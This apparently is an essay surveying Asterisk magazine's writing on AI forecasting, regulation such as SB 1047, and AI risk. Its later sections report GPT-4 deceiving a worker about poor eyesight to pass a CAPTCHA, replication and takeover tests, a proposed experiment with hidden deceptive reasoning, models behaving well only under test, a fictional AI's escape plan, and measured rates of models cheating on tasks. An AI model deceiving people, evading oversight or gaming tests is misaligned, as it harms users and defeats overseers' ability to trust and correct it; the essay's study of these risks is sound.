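Chipmakers could also stack transistors in layers, which might fit ten times as many on a chip by 2030, and chips designed only for AI might run up to ten times faster. But Constantin thought memory could be a tighter limit. A chip has to keep fetching the model's numbers from memory, and over 20 years the speed of that transfer had grown 30-fold while calculating speed grew 90,000-fold. About two and a half months of a six-month training run already went to moving data. If developers would accept no more than double that delay, the computing used to train a model could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. The trend at the time pointed to 631-fold growth by 2030. She wrote that in the slow case, GPT-5 would arrive in 2040.

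OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The name doesn't show how much computing the model used, but the figures on computing also went against the slow case. In his 2026 lecture *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy puts growth in AI's demand for computing at about fourfold a year, which would use up in one year the growth Constantin allowed for the whole decade. Her limit assumed that developers would keep processing the same amount of data between model updates, but they can process more. Each chip they add also brings its own memory, so a larger cluster can move more data at once.

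Constantin was more accurate about the chips themselves. Hennessy shows that new generations are taking longer to arrive and that demand is growing about twice as fast as chips improve. Companies have made up much of the difference by buying more chips. This helps a regulator with a chip registry, because huge data centres are hard to hide. Constantin also predicted that if scaling stalled, developers would turn to better algorithms and to small models for particular tasks, which would make the regulator's job harder. One such model was Alpaca, which researchers had trained for less than $100 by starting from an existing model.

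### The nuclear comparison

Governments have before controlled a dangerous technology by restricting its scarce ingredients. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* (2023), Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, asked why only nine countries have the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s. After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with the means and motive to follow. Since then only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa gave them up.

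Robichaud argues that most countries that could have built a nuclear bomb decided it wasn't worth it. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that went without one. Exporters restricted sensitive equipment, inspectors raised the risk of getting caught, and countries that cheated faced sanctions or even air strikes. Over time, a norm against acquiring the weapons took hold, which he thought might matter most. These restraints developed slowly. Robichaud compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in its early years, when it had no effective means of verification, to a white picket fence.

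He drew three lessons for AI. Weak early rules can grow stronger after warning signs. Regulators need to find the scarce ingredient, which for bombs is enriched uranium or plutonium and for AI is probably computing power. And norms can stop people from building what they are able to build. He also noted limits to the comparison. Inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like, but experts don't agree on which AI activities are dangerous. Keeping military and civilian uses apart wouldn't solve the problem, since a civilian AI system could also escape control. The norm against nuclear weapons grew out of Hiroshima, and AI has had no equivalent event.

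Later writers disagreed about the same nuclear comparison. The think tank CNAS (2024) wanted countries to build on the nuclear system, with controls running from AI chip manufacture to the finished model. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that the differences outweigh the similarities, because tens of firms in many countries develop AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* added that AI may help a country build a weapon but isn't one itself, and that physics PhDs also help but aren't regulated like weapons.

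The nuclear comparison works best for training the largest models, which requires scarce ingredients. It works badly once a company publishes a model, because people can download the model but not plutonium. Robichaud also mentions that the nuclear system kept most countries from getting the bomb but did much less to restrain those that already had it. At the end of the Cold War, the two superpowers still had 57,000 warheads. If the main danger comes from the leading AI companies, this failure is more relevant than the system's success in limiting the number of nuclear states.

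### The fight over SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most powerful models take precautions against catastrophe. Opposition grew rapidly online that spring. In May Asterisk published *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, a defence of the bill by Zvi Mowshowitz, condensed from a longer post on his blog. The magazine had published policy ideas before, but this article took a side on a bill that legislators were about to vote on.

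The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, at a likely cost of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and to models that performed as well. Mowshowitz estimated that no model then available qualified. During training, a developer had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and write a safety plan. The plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capabilities or couldn't use them. Hazardous capabilities included helping to create weapons of mass destruction, causing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or through crimes the AI committed autonomously, and anything equally serious. The developer had to add safeguards before release and report every year afterwards. It could get an exemption from most of these requirements by showing that the model was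 safe or no more capable than others already considered safe.

Mowshowitz thought many critics hadn't read the bill. Brian Chau's group, Alliance for the Future, had warned that a new Frontier Model Division would have police powers and could jail researchers. But the state attorney general would enforce the law, and only people who deliberately lied to the government in writing risked prosecution. Mowshowitz went too far, however, in denying that the bill created a new regulatory agency. By his own account, developers would have to implement the division's guidance and the division would process their certifications, which is much of what a regulator does, even if the attorney general brings the lawsuits.

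The argument about open models was closer. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center and later a mentor in Asterisk's blogging fellowship, claimed the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Mowshowitz replied that no existing open model was large enough to count, and that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. He was right on both points. He thought Meta's largest Llama 3 model might qualify, but Meta later reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, well under the limit. Ball, however, was talking about new models. To get an exemption, a developer had to vouch for versions that other people might make from its model, and its safeguards had to stop anyone from using hazardous capabilities. A company that publishes its weights can't prevent strangers from training the safeguards away. Ball exaggerated when he said "all", but the developer of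 a very powerful open model would have had good reason to worry.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to the bill covering smaller models that matched the big ones. Mowshowitz answered that the bill was meant to cover dangerous abilities and used size only to estimate them. The reply is fair, but it weakens his assurance that small developers would be unaffected for years. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Alexander's review of Bio Anchors found, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model with about a ninth of the computing power. Small developers would then have depended on exemptions.

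Mowshowitz conceded that the bill's drafting had two faults. First, someone could take a weak model, train it much further and leave the original developer responsible for the result. He suggested passing responsibility to the new developer once the extra training used a quarter as much computing as the original training, or 10²⁶ calculations, whichever was lower. Second, the bill judged a model's danger by comparing what its user could do with what someone without access to any covered model could do, which would make less sense as such models became common. He proposed comparing the user with someone who had access to models already known to be safe.

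Wiener's later amendments fixed the first fault much as Mowshowitz had suggested, by making anyone who spent more than $10 million and used more than 3 × 10²⁵ calculations on further training responsible for the new model. They also dropped the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges, and required "reasonable care" from developers instead of reasonable assurance. Critics had described these provisions inaccurately, but the legislature apparently decided they weren't necessary.

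The amended bill passed in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

A year later to the day, he signed another bill of Wiener's, SB 53. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and counts the computing a developer uses to modify an earlier model. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, not to the small companies Chilson was worried about. These large developers must publish their safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state's existing emergency services office. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require developers to give assurance that a model is safe before releasing it. Large developers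 must also send the emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This is close to what Cotra had wanted outsiders to see, but the summaries aren't public.

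## Explaining and criticising the case for AI risk

The regulations that Asterisk's writers proposed or defended make sense only if advanced AI could do enormous harm. The editors gave their reasons for thinking it could in *Why Worry?* (2023), the editorial of the AI issue. When they began the issue, they expected mainly to have to persuade people to take the subject seriously. By the time it came out, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had publicly expressed concern, and the British prime minister had called AI an existential risk. A backlash had followed, and the editors wrote mostly for the sceptics.

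They thought sceptics had reason to suspect Silicon Valley hype and to distrust people who make a living by building AI or by protecting others from it. They also thought it reasonable to ask how a computer program could take over anything physical, what the effort would cost, and whether talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. They agreed that LLMs didn't live up to the hype and that slowing AI down would have drawbacks, and they didn't want anyone to accept the danger on the word of professors or chief executives.

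The editors based their own argument on the past decade, in which AI systems had become more capable as developers trained them with more computing power. They saw no reason why human intelligence should be the limit, or why such profitable progress should stop. If the trend continued, AI would match or exceed people within their lifetimes. They admitted that progress might stall, that a very capable AI might have no goals of its own, and that politicians and executives might be sensible about what they handed over to it, but they didn't want to count on any of this. They called an AI takeover "a real and plausible threat", but said that nobody had yet convinced them that doom was certain.

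The trend gives a reason to expect more capable AI, but not AI that tries to take control. The editors left that part of the case to the experts who had already made it at length. They didn't answer the question about the physical world either. Other contributors to the issue took up both points.

### Three views of the danger

In "A Field Guide to AI Safety", Kelsey Piper asked why anyone would build a technology that many AI researchers think could kill everyone. She answered that researchers disagree profoundly about what the danger is, and so about what would help. She estimated that between 100 and 1,000 people were working on the problem. Some thought they faced near-certain death, while colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 per cent. They often disagreed more about how the economy would respond to weak AI, or how easily an AI could design a better bacterium, than about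 computing.

The oldest view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he founded. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a computing pioneer who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky thinks intelligence has a critical point, which humans have passed and chimpanzees haven't. An AI that passed it could copy and modify itself, and would soon be far more intelligent than people. Researchers would get one attempt at alignment, because they wouldn't notice their mistakes until the system was superhuman. Nearly aligning the system wouldn't help, since its much stronger successor might be nothing like it. Most people who believe this want to stop building powerful AI until someone has a better idea. Piper reports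 that Yudkowsky put the chance of extinction at 99 per cent if anyone builds superhuman AI in anything like current circumstances.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, also influenced this group. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Tom Ough wrote a history of the institute for issue 08.

Piper associates a different view with Open Philanthropy, especially Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, and with Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. They worry that the method teaches AI to give answers people like, whether or not they are true. Cotra's example is an AI trained by the Catholic Church around 1500, which would have been marked down for saying the Earth goes round the sun. An AI trained this way can be useful enough to sell long before anyone knows whether it is aligned. Companies might then fill the economy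 with billions of AIs, which could take control through their numbers, speed and position even if none was smarter than a person. Karnofsky warned that people could "sleepwalk into AI catastrophe" in this way.

This group expects AI to improve gradually, so it thinks methods developed on today's models may work on later ones. It wants researchers to measure what models can do, check whether they are aligned, and use moderately powerful AI to help align the next generation. It also thinks people will be safer if they keep control of things like the chip supply.

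Many researchers at the AI companies were more optimistic. They expected existing methods to be roughly good enough and mistakes to be obvious and easy to fix. In one version of this view, an AI that doesn't do what its users want won't sell, so companies will have to solve alignment anyway and a pause would achieve nothing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, claimed that his proposal would guarantee steerable AI. Piper called this claim false and "frankly, unserious". She thought it was too soon to dismiss the optimists' view in general, but considered it a bad sign that engineers so often had to fix new problems in their models' behaviour.

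She concluded that when experts disagree this much, whoever gets there first shouldn't make the decision alone. If they disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, nobody would let it take off. Readers can accept this argument without choosing among the three views, which makes it more persuasive than any of them alone. But it leaves open who should decide instead, and an optimist could reply that grounding the plane also does harm.

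Piper raised fewer objections to Open Philanthropy's view than to the others. The printed essay doesn't mention that Open Philanthropy funded the magazine, a disclosure the editors' current policy would require.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, supports her description of a divided field. Many of the experts held the traditional view that the main threat is misaligned AI taking over, but the interviewer met more opposition to this view than expected and thought the field was more divided than outsiders might infer.

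### What a safety test can show

If progress is gradual, someone has to notice when AI becomes dangerous. Beth Barnes led ARC Evals, a small group that tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), Barnes explained that the group wanted to know whether the model could "autonomously replicate", meaning copy itself to another server and earn the money to keep running there. The testers assumed that no human would try to stop it. She focused on autonomous replication because most technologies do harm only when a person decides to use them, but an AI that acted alone wouldn't have that limit.

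The group considered the easiest route to a takeover, picked out the hardest steps and watched how the model failed at them. Then a person helped it by browsing the web on its instructions, choosing the best of several answers, or correcting its factual mistakes. The group wanted to estimate the most the model could do, so that a small improvement after release wouldn't invalidate the result. In one test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to help it past a CAPTCHA. Barnes found that the model understood its complicated set-up surprisingly well but was bad at adapting its knowledge to the specific situation. She said that models could already do many of the basic parts of replication, which partly answers the editors' question about how a program could act in the world.

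She acknowledged that the tests had limits. Her group had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4 on the tasks, so they could only guess which failures that training would remove. They had also tested earlier versions of the model, which were worse at solving problems than the released one. Testers can try far fewer prompts than the public will. The tests also mainly measured ability. A model that always said it loved humanity might not mean it, because training might have taught it only to say so, or because it might recognise a test and behave well until the test was over.

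Barnes suggested a way to test the training methods themselves. One team would train a model to reason deceptively in hidden notes while sounding kind in its visible ones. An AI company, seeing only the visible notes, would then try to make the model honest. If the hidden notes were still deceptive afterwards, nobody should trust the company's method. To avoid creating something dangerous, the first team could train the model to make snide remarks in its hidden notes instead.

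*Intelligence Testing*, an interview in Asterisk's next issue, described the science of such testing as very underdeveloped. Barnes later founded METR. When Rob Wiblin introduced her on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said METR probably had the best tests of whether AI could replicate itself or speed up AI research. In that interview, *The most important graph in AI right now*, Barnes warned that models might soon reason well without writing their reasoning out in English, where people can check it.

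Barnes also wanted companies to pass a safety test before building a much larger model, as well as before releasing it, since using a model inside a company could be almost as risky as releasing it. She hoped companies would take on more of the responsibility for arguing that their models would stay below the danger threshold, even as outsiders found better ways to use them. Evaluators would later check those predictions and might test a company's models more often if it had underestimated progress.

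### Underestimating unfamiliar minds

Robert Long's article for the issue, *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* (2023), explained why a failed test can mislead. Psychologists once overestimated animals' intelligence, most famously that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' faces. In reaction, the behaviourists refused to discuss animal minds and missed abilities that their narrow experiments couldn't reveal. Gibbons, for example, seemed unable to use tools laid on the ground, because their hands are bad at picking things up from there, but they could use tools hung from a branch. Long saw a parallel in GPT-3, which often failed at word problems until users prompted it to work through them by adding "Let's think step by step". He thought that calling a language model "just" a predictor of the next word repeated the behaviourists'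 mistake. He cited a model that researchers had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers to many different questions were then consistent with that change, and it even recommended the tower to visitors to Italy.

Long's comparison has held up in one respect, because developers have since made models much more capable by training them to reason at length before answering. But he also pointed out that the Clever Hans problem may be worse for AI. Developers train models to please people, and a user who expects a model to seem conscious may get answers that make it seem so. Evidence of a model's abilities is therefore much easier to trust than its statements about its feelings. Asterisk published another article on AI minds, "What Is It Like to Be a Bot?", in issue 09.

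### Is doom certain?

In *More Was Possible*, published in September 2025, Collier applied the editors' earlier doubts about certain doom to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whatever its makers intended, and that the world should stop trying to build one. Collier said that she too worries about superintelligent AI, but that they argue badly for their conclusion. She thought this mattered even to people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears, because different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and policies. Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz had both recommended the book to general readers despite disagreeing with parts of it.

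Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to build a superintelligence, but later decided that a superintelligence would be deadly. Collier says that most people in AI safety probably entered the field because of him in some way. MIRI now thinks the rest of the field is deluding itself, and other safety organisations think MIRI's plan to restrict chips is impossible to carry out.

Collier's main objection concerns fast takeoff, a sudden rise of AI from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, and that people almost never solve a hard technical problem without learning from failures. Collier answers that this assumes a superintelligence so different from present AI that studying present AI can't help. That would require a fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention in two sentences of their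 introduction and don't defend. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks people will have more than one attempt. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but AI has taken years to cross that range.

Collier also argues that the book's thesis predates the technology it discusses. Yudkowsky worked out most of it between 2005 and 2008, when he imagined AI that programmers would write by hand and had little faith in neural networks, the basis of every leading model today. The book now says that developers can't control what AI will want because they grow it instead of crafting it, but Yudkowsky already expected alien values when he thought people would craft it. The chapter on why AI would kill everyone answers five objections, such as that AI might trade with humans or keep them as pets, and all five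 could have been raised in 2008. Collier adds that models learn from human writing and that their misbehaviour has had understandable causes. Chatbots flatter users, for instance, because flattery keeps people using them.

The age of the thesis is a weak argument against it, because someone can reach the same conclusion from old and new evidence without being wrong. Collier's stronger criticism is that the authors use facts about current AI when these help their case and call current AI irrelevant when they don't.

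Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied on LessWrong in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) to an earlier version of the review, in which Collier had called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". Harms disagreed. He argued that the book's claims that AI minds are alien, that training can't reliably make them kind, and that almost any AI would find power useful don't depend on how fast AI improves. In the book's fictional takeover, the AI can't improve itself much until people have already lost control, and Harms said this was a deliberate choice to show that the argument didn't need an explosion. He also pointed out that continuous progress needn't be slow. AI 2027 extended existing trends and still ended up with an intelligence explosion.

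Harms then distinguished how much people learn beforehand from how many attempts they get, which Collier had treated together. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, but they still have only one chance to deflect it. Similarly, he argued, aligning weaker AIs would teach researchers something useful, but it wouldn't give them a second attempt at aligning the first AI strong enough to take over the world.

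Collier replied in the comments that she had considered several more careful terms but chosen the most extreme one, which she now agreed was inaccurate. She still thought the book's argument needed a radical discontinuity between the dangerous AI and earlier systems. In the book's story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and devises an escape plan that succeeds. If Sable is only a stronger version of models that people have already studied, she asked, why would nothing they had learned help to contain it? She would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high, but this one was supposed to show that everyone would die.

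She also rejected the idea that any misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in such stories would need many slow experiments. She expected a wide range of AIs to surpass human experts but still be unable to defeat humanity alone, and she thought the outcome would then depend on how people and other AIs responded.

Another commenter found errors in Collier's account of Sable. Collier had said, for example, that Sable developed a private language for its thoughts, when its engineers had built one in from the start. She conceded that she should have been more specific, but pointed to a later passage in which Sable's thoughts change into something its makers can't read. A third commenter agreed that this version of her point still worked.

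Collier won the argument about certainty. Someone who appears to be Harms agreed in a reply that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that superintelligence would kill everyone. He had read the book as a case for extreme danger, while she had judged it by the certainty its title claims. Piper had described almost the same disagreement in 2023, when she wrote that many of Yudkowsky's critics, if pressed, would accept that he might be right about the danger and object only to his confidence.

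Harms persuaded Collier to change what her review said about the intelligence explosion. The passage now discusses "fast takeoff", no longer says that everything rests on it, and notes that Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs it. She left other disputed statements unchanged. The review still says that Yudkowsky and Soares believe studying current systems can't "teach us anything at all", although Harms pointed out that they call researchers who study the insides of those systems heroes. It also still says they believe computing power will become largely irrelevant. Harms had never heard Yudkowsky say this, and the belief would be odd given that he and Soares want to ration chips.

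Harms was also right that practising on weak AI isn't a second attempt at the dangerous kind. But this supports the book's argument less than he suggests, because engineers often succeed at the first full attempt after enough practice on smaller ones. Success depends on how much of the practice carries over, and neither Harms nor Collier could show that. Collier thought companies could fix many known faults, including cheating on tasks, if they made it a priority. A commenter replied that companies had known about the cheating before release and hadn't been able to fix it in time.

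More recent results partly support each side. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a set of 25 test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. This gap suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But no company has needed to get the rate to zero, and a single failure might be catastrophic if an AI were capable of taking over the world.
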